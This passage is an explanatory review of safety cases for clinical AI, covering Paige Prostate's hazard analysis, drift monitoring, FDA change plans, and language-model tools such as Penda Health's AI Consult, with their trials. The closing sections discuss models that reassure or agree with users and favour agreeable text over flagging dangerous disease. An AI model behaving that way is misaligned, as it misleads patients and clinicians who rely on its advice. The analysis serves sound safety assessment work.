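Developers usually finish their safety evidence before they know which hospitals will use the system. Each hospital has its own scanners, databases and working habits, and any of these can create a danger the developer did not foresee. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Paige Prostate, a system that helps pathologists find and grade cancer in prostate biopsies. The safety case covers one of the three NHS hospitals that tried the system in the Articulate Pro study. Two of the paper's seven authors worked for Paige, the vendor, so the case is not an independent review.

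### The route from biopsy to report

The team began by mapping the clinical workflow. A clinician takes needle samples from several parts of the prostate, and laboratory staff slice, stain and scan them. Paige's detection model labels each slide as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the most suspicious spot and displays a tissue map that fades out areas it classifies as benign. A second model measures the cancer and gives it a Gleason score, which normally runs from 6 to 10 and is higher for more aggressive disease. The pathologist can click an "AI button" to see these results, and then makes the diagnosis.

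The team also mapped how data moves between the computer systems. The hospital did not want Paige's software to have direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital's laboratory database selects the right slides by their specimen and stain codes, and software removes the identifiers before the slides go to Paige. When the results return, the database has to match them to the right patients.

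This privacy measure created a new risk that a pathologist would see one patient's result beside another patient's slides. The hospital's IT specialists responded with "contextual launch", which creates a unique link for each patient inside the laboratory database. The team judged that the new control offset the new risk but left the overall risk of a wrong result no lower than before.

The other two hospitals connected the system differently. One linked it to a specimen-tracking system, and the other exported images once a day and uploaded them to the cloud. Neither could reuse this part of the argument without checking its own connections.

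### Five guidewords and eight hazards

Clinicians, machine learning specialists and safety engineers used a technique called SHARD to find the hazards. For each flow of information, they asked what would happen if it were missing (omission), present when it should not be (commission), early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards in the clinical workflow. They then asked the same questions about the technical workflow, with help from the pathology department's IT manager, to find the causes.

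| Guideword | Hazard | Causes | Main controls | Probability, severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | H1: A cancerous slide gets a "not suspicious" label. | Model error; mismatched patient | Vendor's tests, patient-specific link, training, pathologist's decision, extra staining | Low, significant | Moderate |
| Commission | H2: A benign slide gets a "suspicious" label. | Model error; mismatched patient | As for H1, plus the marked spot, which the pathologist can check | Low, significant | Moderate |
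| Incorrect | H3: The label is right, but the marked spot is benign. | Model error | Vendor's tests, tissue map, training, pathologist's decision | Low, negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | H4: The map omits part of the cancer. | Model error | Vendor's tests, training, pathologist's decision | Low, minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H5: The map shows the cancer and some benign tissue. | Model error | As for H4 | Medium, minor | Moderate |
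| Incorrect | H6: The map shows only benign tissue. | Model error | As for H4 | Low, minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H7: The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's. | Grading model's output | As for H4 | Medium, moderate | Moderate |
| Late | H8: The result is delayed. | Software failure, slow processing, or a model that does not start | Retries, error messages, reporting without AI | Low, negligible | Minor |

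"Early" produced no hazard, because the team saw no practical meaning in an early result here.

The team assigned the ratings by judgement because it had no counts of how often each error occurred. "Low" probability means rare, and "significant" severity means death or permanent harm. Together they give a moderate risk, which the team's rules allow if the benefits outweigh it. At medium probability, H1 and H2 would become major risks, which the hospital would have to reduce. Whether the whole system is acceptable therefore depends on these errors being rare.

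The probabilities describe errors on single slides, while the severities describe the harm a wrong diagnosis could do to a patient. Most slide errors would not lead to a wrong diagnosis, because a patient has several slides and cancer often appears on more than one. The method therefore overstates the risk to patients, but only if the probability estimates are about right.

Comparing the list with the developer's hazard log showed what installation had changed. The log contained one general hazard of false grading or measurement, which the team split into H4 to H7. Three of these concern the tissue map, which the version authorised in the United States did not have. The team also saw H2, H3, H5 and H7 happen with real patients. On one slide, for example, the marker pointed to benign tissue while the cancer, 0.6 mm across, was elsewhere.

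### A bow tie for the misplaced marker

The team drew H3, the misplaced marker, as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and controls on the right limit the harm it does. If all the controls are on the right, the team should look for a way to prevent the hazard.

H3 occurs when the model picks the wrong area, and it results in the pathologist missing the cancer on that slide. Testing the model helps prevent the error. The tissue map limits the harm by showing every suspicious area and discouraging the pathologist from looking at only one.

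This consequence has already occurred once, in an earlier study without the map, when a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer but then saw Paige's marker on benign tissue and changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues nevertheless rated the severity as negligible, because pathologists at the hospital had still found the cancer when the marker was wrong. They accept that the observation period limits this conclusion and that the rating would have to change if pathologists became less vigilant. A reviewer could also object that the ratings are supposed to describe the risk before a clinician intervenes, but this one depends on what clinicians do.

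### Following a missed cancer to its claim

The top claim in the safety argument is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of installing the system. The argument divides this claim by hazard and then by cause. For H1, a cancerous slide labelled "not suspicious", it leads to two claims:

| Cause | Claim | Evidence a reviewer would want |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the cancer, for example on an out-of-focus slide. | The vendor's tests, user instructions, training and extra staining control this error. | The miss rate on this hospital's slides, and the share of misses that pathologists catch |
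| The result belongs to another patient. | The patient-specific link controls this error. | Trials in which staff send slides with known results through the whole route |

Jia and colleagues marked both claims as undeveloped, meaning the argument does not yet support them, and left the hospital's evaluation and safety teams to provide the evidence.

The extra staining, called immunohistochemistry, is also a weaker control than it looks. It helps pathologists settle doubtful areas, but they order it only after noticing something doubtful. If the model labels a slide as clear and the pathologist agrees, nobody has a reason to order the stain.

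### What Articulate Pro adds

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) presented the study's results a year later. The study covered 1,613 cases at the three hospitals, and pathologists reported 1,049 of them with AI assistance. Paige employees again co-wrote the paper, although the company took no part in the analysis.

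The study had four phases: a baseline without AI, a small pilot, second reading, and routine use with the AI available from the start. In the second-reading phase, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before looking at Paige's output. They used extra staining or a colleague's opinion to settle important disagreements. This changed the diagnosis or grade of 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment or monitoring.

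In one of these cases, the diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, but the pathologist had already seen the spot. The pathologist had considered ordering the extra stain but waited because the AI's opinion was coming. Knowing that a second reader is available can change how carefully people resolve their doubts on the first read.

The results bear on several claims that a safety case might make:

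| Claim | Relevant result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can run the system in routine work. | Problems with the AI platform excluded only 14 of 1,660 cases. | Good, though nobody recorded technical faults systematically |
| Second reading changes some reports. | 21 of 386 changed. | Good |
| The changes make reports more accurate. | Pathologists reviewed the disagreements, but no independent panel set the correct diagnosis. | Partial |
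| The model rarely misses a patient's cancer. | It flagged no slide for two of about 740 patients with a final diagnosis of cancer. | Only for cancers that somebody found |
| Each result reaches the right patient. | The study reports no count of mismatches. | None |
| Patients live longer or avoid harm. | The study did not follow outcomes. | None |

The miss rate depends on a reference standard that included the AI's own input. If the model and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the study counted the case as a correct negative. All the pathologists specialized in this kind of biopsy, so the results are weak evidence of how well generalists would catch the model's errors.

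Another finding affects the controls for H1, because the safety case relies on the extra stain to control missed cancers. With AI in routine use, the share of cases in which pathologists ordered the stain fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, 26% to 14% at another and 40% to 21% at the third. Browning and colleagues present this as a saving, and it may well be one, but without an independent diagnosis for each patient, nobody can tell how many of the avoided tests were unnecessary.

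The study also provides some of the counts that the hazard ratings lacked. In the second-reading phase, the model's grade differed from the pathologist's in 114 of 281 cancers (41%). The team had rated the likelihood of H7 as "medium", meaning it can happen but not often. If the rating were raised to "high", H7 would become a major risk. The grades differed by more than one step on the five-step scale in only 26 of the 281 cancers (9%), so the hospital could reasonably redefine the hazard as a disagreement large enough to change treatment.

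H2 needs the same review. The model flagged at least one slide in 22 of 65 benign cases during second reading and in 13 of 127 during routine use. The rate per slide is lower because each case had about eight or nine slides, but "rare" now needs justification.

The University of Oxford's title, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, is therefore stronger than the data justify. The study shows that three specialist departments could use the system without any clear shift in their overall mix of diagnoses. At least two of them have since adopted it long term, so monitoring is the best source of the missing evidence.

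### Which assumptions to log

A hospital cannot monitor everything, so it should begin with the assumptions the argument depends on. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose using an operational claim point to mark where the argument relies on such assumptions. It works like an assurance claim point but leads to an argument about what people will do while the system is in use.

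One example is an insulin pump that is safe "for routine use". Staff procedures, patient training and follow-up visits have to keep the use routine. The hazard list needs both kinds of claim point, because a reviewer will ask whether the list was complete at the start and whether staff would recognise a new hazard later.

A log for the prostate system might contain these entries:

| Assumption | Check during use |
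|---|---|
| New slides resemble those in the tests. | Share of slides flagged each week, by scanner and staining method |
| Each result reaches the right patient. | Slides with known results, sent through the system after every change to the database |
| Pathologists still examine all the tissue. | Independent rereading of a random sample of benign reports |
| The installed version is the one the testers examined. | Comparison with the hospital's software inventory |
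| The hazard list is still complete. | Regular review of incidents and near misses |

Each entry also needs an owner, a limit and an action to take if the result exceeds the limit. Without these, staff could collect the figures for years and never act on them.

### A measured case of drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's inputs or performance after its developers set it up. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a change. In 2023, they ran Google's mammography model silently at 12 screening sites in London, after using data from 2016 to set its threshold for recalling women.

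| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate at the original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader's rate in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate at the new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader's rate in the same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The model still ranked the mammograms well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But the scores had shifted upwards, so the threshold was no longer right. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem, even though the model was recommending recall for two to three times as many women as the first reader.

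The team noticed after about two weeks because it was watching the recall rate, which is available as soon as the model has read the images. Accuracy takes much longer to measure. In the retrospective part of the study, the researchers followed women for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed.

Early signals like this are noisy. Suppose a service screens 400 women a week and the model normally recalls 6% of them, or 24. Chance alone would produce about 15 to 33 recalls in most weeks, so a true rise to 8%, or 32 recalls, could go unnoticed. Over four weeks the usual range is 77 to 115, so the same rise, to 128 recalls, would stand out. The service would find only about three cancers a week, far too few to monitor sensitivity.

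An upgrade to other equipment can suddenly change a model's output. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that a model's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, even though the model itself had not changed. They were studying screening records from 2016 to 2019, but a hospital using the model live would have had to deal with the extra recalls.

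### When the advice changes the evidence

Even when outcomes are available, they may mislead, because the model's advice can change them. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 correct alarms, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those patients. The records will show only 60 cases, so the positive predictive value will appear to be 60%. A model retrained on these records may learn that the other 40 patients were never at risk.

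In diagnosis, the bias usually makes the model look more accurate than it is. When the model misses a cancer, a pathologist reassured by its output may miss it too, and the final report will then match the model's wrong answer.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an audit for software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Staff first run the software with its results hidden and compare those results with the radiologists' reports. Experts review the disagreements, and staff repeat the audit once the software is live. Under the guidance, a hospital that only wants to detect change doesn't have to establish the true diagnosis in every case, as long as it uses the same method each time.

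Auditing only the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree is affordable, but it cannot find errors that they share. If radiologists begin to follow the software without thinking, disagreements will fall, which will look like an improvement. An unexplained fall in disagreement therefore deserves investigation as much as a rise.

A hospital can reduce the problem by having pathologists record an opinion on a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's output, as they did in Articulate Pro. Independent readers can also re-examine a sample of cases that both the model and the pathologist called benign. If they find no missed cancers in 300 such cases, the rule of three would support a claim that fewer than 1% of these cases contain one.

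### When to switch the system off, and who decides

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. This could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until staff understand the cause. More serious changes could justify suspending the software. The college lets each hospital set the limits, because they should depend on the clinical risk.

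A rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% between two audits could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if each covered 500.

A hospital should respond to some events without waiting for statistics. If it uses the prostate system, it could decide in advance to suspend it if one result reaches the wrong patient's record, or if somebody installs a version that nobody has tested locally. Pathologists can then report without AI, which is why Jia and colleagues considered delayed results almost harmless. This fallback works only while the department has enough pathologists who are still used to working unaided. A breast-screening service that had replaced its second reader with AI would have to find another reader at once if it suspended the system.

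Manufacturers must monitor their products across all their customers, while each hospital is responsible for monitoring and clinical governance at its own site. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each hospital to name one person to oversee monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. It also suggests questions to ask suppliers, such as how they detect drift and whether they retest performance after an update.

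Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can keep the argument true alone. The hospital can trace what happened to its patients but may see only one or two serious errors a year. The manufacturer can combine reports from many hospitals, but only if the hospitals send them. If a separate company supplies the platform that runs the model, the contract should also specify who keeps the logs.

### Updates and the predetermined change control plan

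The usual remedy for drift is to adjust or retrain the model, but evidence gathered on the old version may not apply to the new one. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules. When a hospital ran both versions on the same scans, their nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the differences in measured size were large enough to alter follow-up.

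In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain changes to an AI-enabled device in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

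A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The example in this table is invented:

| Part | Example for a mammography model |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | After an upgrade to the mammography machines, the developer may reset the recall threshold within a stated range. |
| Methods for developing, validating and introducing them | The developer tests the new threshold on recent images from upgraded machines, including at least 300 known cancers. Sensitivity and recall rate must both meet limits set in advance. |
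| Assessment of their impact | A higher threshold could miss cancers and a lower one could overwhelm clinics. The developer explains how the tests limit both risks. |

This plan would not cover a new network design, or using the model to replace a human reader when it was originally authorised only to assist one. Changes outside an authorised plan still need the regulator's review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

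The example also shows why fast updates are hard to test well. With about eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 300 cancers would take about 37,500 screenings. The developer would have to combine data from many hospitals, which would meanwhile have to keep using the old threshold or stop using the model.

Even with an approved plan, a hospital has to keep its own safety case up to date. Staff have to check that the new version works with their equipment and that they know how to catch its errors. The developer should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because small losses can add up over successive versions, as they can over successive non-inferiority trials.

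### Revising confidence from week to week

Most hospitals would revise their safety case at a meeting, after somebody has read the monitoring reports. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a way to do part of this automatically. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it:

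belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight, which makes uncertainty large when there are few observations.

Suppose a hospital claims that the share of slides its model flags stays within agreed limits. During a 48-week pilot, the share stayed within those limits in 47 weeks and fell outside them in one. Belief is 47/50, or 0.94, disbelief is 0.02 and uncertainty is 0.04.

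After ten more weeks, the method first adds the new counts to the old ones. It then applies a penalty for any violations by moving some of the belief to disbelief. The share it moves depends on the disbelief calculated from the new weeks alone. With two violations in ten weeks, that disbelief is 2/12, or 17%. If the method moves exactly this share, the results are:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
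|---|---|---|---|
| After the pilot | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After ten weeks with no violations | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| After ten weeks with two violations, before the penalty | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After ten weeks with two violations and the penalty | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Confidence falls faster after a bad week than it rises after a good one. Herd and colleagues chose this asymmetry instead of simply adding the counts, as standard probability theory would. The final 0.76 is therefore a warning signal, not a 76% chance that the claim is true.

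They demonstrated the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator, where the position of every cone is known immediately. A hospital rarely gets the correct diagnosis that quickly and would often have to rely on substitutes such as the share of slides flagged. Ten weeks with a steady share would then raise confidence even if the model had begun to miss more cancers, because an increase in false alarms could keep the share unchanged.

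The method also assumes that monitoring periods are independent, but a faulty scanner could affect several weeks in a row. To avoid constant switching between responses, Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists. Waiting would suit a drifting flag rate, but a hospital should act on a mismatched patient record immediately.

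## Arguments for large language models in clinical use

The prostate system produces only a few kinds of output, so its hazard analysis could list what might go wrong with each. A large language model can produce any text. It is a neural network that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next word, and its supplier then trains it further to follow instructions. A clinical developer can use such a model by giving it written instructions, without training anything.

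Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult to check primary-care consultations for errors. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a one-year internship. When an officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

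### Which steps of the argument change

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS addresses traditional ML components, not generative ones. Several of its steps depend on things that the developer of a tool like AI Consult does not know or control:

| Step | Retinal model | General-purpose language model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define inputs and outputs | A scan goes in and one of four referrals comes out. | Any text can go in or come out. | Fix the output format and test on real notes |
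| Justify the training data | The developer chose and labelled the scans. | The supplier discloses little about the data. | Build and justify a local test set |
| Test the model | The same scan gives the same answer. | The same note can give different answers. | Run each test case many times |
| Keep the tested version | The developer decides when to change it. | The supplier may change or withdraw it. | Request a dated version and retest before any change |

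*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that developers discover what large language models can do only after training. Leakage is also hard to rule out when the training data are unknown, because the model may have learned from published test questions. Testing on recent, unpublished patient notes reduces this risk.

Variation between runs adds a new source of error. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about a particular case in one run out of 20. A tester who runs the case once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 60 runs without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, and the result would apply only to that case. Penda used a setting that makes GPT-4o's answers less random, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

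The developer controls the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with every request. AI Consult's prompt contains summaries of clinical guidelines, definitions of the three colours and worked examples. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. Rewording the prompt involves the same trade-off as choosing an alarm threshold, but the developer can't calculate the effect in advance. A safety case therefore has to identify the versions of both the prompt and the model.

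### The four parts of the BIG argument

Habli and colleagues designed their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") to cover both kinds of model. An ethics argument sits at the top. It depends on a safety argument for the whole system, which depends in turn on arguments about the models inside it. The table sketches how Penda might fill in each part:

| Part | What it must show | Claim for a consultation checker | Evidence |
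|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | People share the benefits, remaining risks and limits on their autonomy fairly. | No group of patients bears the risk of bad advice without a prospect of benefit. | Results by age, condition and clinic |
| System | The system is safe enough throughout its life, inside and outside its intended setting. | The clinic controls the risks from wrong, missing, late and excessive alerts. | Silent running, response times and studies of what clinicians do with alerts |
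| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements for its task. | With this prompt, this version rarely gives harmful advice and flags most dangerous errors. | Ratings of its output on local notes |
| General-purpose model | The model's broad capabilities do not lead to unacceptable outcomes. | The model lacks each dangerous capability, or safeguards control it. | The supplier's tests, outside audits and attempts to break the safeguards |

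AMLAS supplies the pattern only for the purpose-specific part. Habli and colleagues would also use that part to justify retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A developer of AI Consult could likewise treat the prompt as part of the design that adapts a general model to one task.

The general-purpose part is the least developed. Habli and colleagues adapted it from work on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, and they acknowledge that such arguments have not had independent scrutiny. A claim that GPT-4o cannot help to build a weapon gives little assurance that a patient will receive the right antibiotic. Most of the clinical evidence therefore has to come from the purpose-specific and system parts.

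The system part needs its own evidence because tests of the model's medical knowledge would not reveal hazards such as late answers. At Penda, staff who watched clinicians at work found that answers were arriving too late because many clinics were using the model at once. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds.

The ethics part can also affect safety. To get clinicians to act on red alerts, Penda told each clinician how often they left an alert unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. This may have led clinicians to follow good advice more often, but it could also discourage them from rejecting bad advice. Habli and colleagues treat respect for human autonomy as essential to effective oversight, so a reviewer could ask whether the ranking distinguished between good and bad reasons for ignoring an alert.

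### What medical benchmarks leave out

The most common evidence for a language model is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024. Only 5% of them used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

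Benchmark questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, which patients rarely provide. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 members of the public and three models, including GPT-4o. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios. People who described the same scenarios to a model in their own words and asked for advice identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without a model. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher benchmark score would not show that they do.

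A wrong statement in the question can also mislead a model. On a benchmark of 10,932 questions, adding a plausible falsehood reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. This matters particularly for a tool like AI Consult, which is meant to find mistakes in the notes it receives.

Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions for which clinicians had marked the dangerous answers. On every safety measure, the model's set-up mattered more than its family. A developer therefore can't simply rely on the supplier's score, because the supplier tested a different set-up.

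Model performance can also depend on which patients the questions are about. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that models performed differently on African medical questions than on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Scores for correct answers can also miss omissions. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, found that incomplete answers were the most common safety problem, appearing in 19 studies.

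### Counting harmful advice at Penda

An error and omission study examines what a model wrote about real patients and what it left out. Penda's own staff did one on the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open with a button. They rated the advice in 99 randomly chosen cases and found none of it unsafe.

A larger review reached a different result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had trained physicians assess 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when the tool used GPT-4o:

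| Finding | Consultations |
|---|---|
| The clinician's initial notes raised a safety concern. | 547 (37%) |
| The model's advice followed local guidelines. | 1,455 (99%) |
| The model invented or misread something. | 50 (3.4%) |
| The model gave potentially harmful advice. | 115 (7.8%) |
| The final notes included the harmful advice, fully or partly. | 67 (4.6%) |
| The tool fully or partly reduced a risk in the initial notes. | 118 (8.0%) |

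If 7.8% of the advice in the internal audit had been harmful by the physicians' standard, the chance of Penda's staff finding no harmful advice would have been only about 1 in 3,000. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the raters probably also applied different standards. Anyone making a confidence argument for either figure would have to explain who judged the harm and how.

The figures of 99% for following guidelines and 7.8% for harmful advice describe the same outputs. Advice that is mostly sound can still include an inappropriate drug or omit a dangerous diagnosis, and these were the most common faults. A safety requirement should therefore limit harmful content directly rather than rely on an overall quality score.

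The tool reduced a risk in more consultations than the number in which it introduced harmful advice, but the harms differed in severity, so the counts do not show which effect was larger. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed by this advice. Clinicians decided when to use the tool, so the results may not apply to a version that checks every visit.

### Better notes or better care

The second version of AI Consult, which runs automatically, went to about half of Penda's clinicians in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in about every 14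 visits.

This is encouraging, but in the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those without it. The gap grew after Penda introduced coaching, local champions and the performance rankings. A clinic that installed the tool without this support could not rely on the same result. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which gives a reviewer another reason to want independent evidence.

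Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, grade the visits. Its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians' grades showed 13% fewer. Model graders are practical for checking thousands of notes, but they may overrate notes shaped by a similar model's advice. A developer who uses a model grader needs to compare its grades with those of clinicians, as with any other reference standard.

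Physician raters have a related weakness, because they see only the notes. If the tool prompts a clinician to write more, the notes may improve while the patient's care stays the same. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

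For 59 patients, academic doctors who had only the written records judged the plans as well:

| | Academic doctors | Physicians who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error before the feedback | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the feedback | 16 percentage points lower | 4 percentage points lower |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The researchers chose these patients because the examining physician had seen a serious problem or a large change, so the error rates are unusually high. The academic doctors were also more highly trained and may have been right about some of the benefits, particularly for high blood pressure. But across the 450 patients in the main comparison, the examining physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones.

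The health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that clinicians can filter out bad advice.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed patients instead of relying on notes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version of the decision support software, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning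 with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Adjustment was necessary because the groups were unevenly spread; at one clinic, for example, 329 patients were in the tool's group and 24 in the other. But the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, so neither figure supports a claim that patients did better with the tool.

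The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Their estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Given the results from Nigeria, better notes are only weak evidence of better care.

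Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms. Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Even if they were right every time, no serious harms from the tool among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,600. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so that rate would mean over 200 serious harms a year.

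The trial also showed how clinicians responded to red alerts. Physicians judged 918 of 1,000 alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, and the physicians considered 716 of their responses unjustified. At least 634 of those unjustified responses must have been to alerts among the 918. The hazard analysis should therefore cover clinicians ignoring good advice as well as automation bias.

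### Which results newer models have overtaken

GPT-4o was not OpenAI's strongest model even when the trial began, and the company has since released much better ones. The 2024 rates of invented and harmful content are therefore an outdated measure of what language models can do. Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial results as a "temporal benchmark" for the same reason. Some of the old errors came from misread abbreviations, which a newer model might well avoid.

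The findings about people are harder to dismiss, because a better model cannot help if clinicians ignore its alerts, and it still receives only the information they write down. In Nigeria, giving the model the symptoms the examining physician had recorded improved its feedback but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's.

A stronger model may also be less suitable for a particular clinic. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length, because late advice was no use to a clinician who had already explained the treatment. Higher benchmark scores alone would therefore not justify switching models.

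### The case against autonomous triage

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that no evidence yet shows language models can safely decide how urgently a new patient needs care with little or no help from a clinician. Eight of the paper's 13 authors hold positions at the company Atman Labs. The group is more concerned about missing information than about the models' medical knowledge. For example, a woman might report a headache without mentioning that it reached its worst within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would ask about this, but a model might suggest migraine and routine follow-up without asking.

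Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When models received 20% of a full history, the share of cases in which they identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards probable and agreeable text and does not account for the much greater harm of missing a dangerous disease.

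That explanation is plausible but does not prove that the problem is permanent, because a developer can train or instruct a model to ask about danger signs. The argument about evidence is stronger. In one study of an autonomous system, the model's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations after the researchers excluded cases in which the system had low confidence. The diagnoses matched in 87.0% of the excluded cases. Passing uncertain cases to a doctor is a reasonable safeguard, but the 96.3% figure then supports a claim about a system that still needs doctors.

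Developers could answer the objection by testing models with incomplete histories and giving missed emergencies more weight than unnecessary referrals, as Sivanathan and colleagues propose. A developer might require the model to ask about sudden onset in at least 99% of headache consultations where the patient has not mentioned it. By the rule of three, about 300 independent consultations without a failure would support the claim that the model meets this requirement.

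### Whether to examine a model's values

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, want developers to test a model and also explain why its behaviour should be good for patients. They compare this explanation with biological plausibility, the account of how a treatment could work that usually accompanies an application to a regulator. A developer would describe the values the model should follow, how training instils them and how continued oversight would detect departures from them.

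Their main concern is mental health support, where a model that always reassures people may please them but worsen their condition. A test of single answers could miss harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on the model. Similarly, a consultation checker that tends to agree with its user may approve a wrong diagnosis.

In a safety case, this argument could strengthen the general-purpose part, which provides little evidence about everyday clinical behaviour. But a clinical developer would need information about training that suppliers may not disclose. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have few reliable ways to measure whether training has instilled the intended values. A plausible explanation can't replace evidence about outcomes. The kidney-injury alert also had a sensible rationale, but it produced no overall benefit.

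### The harm of withholding a useful system

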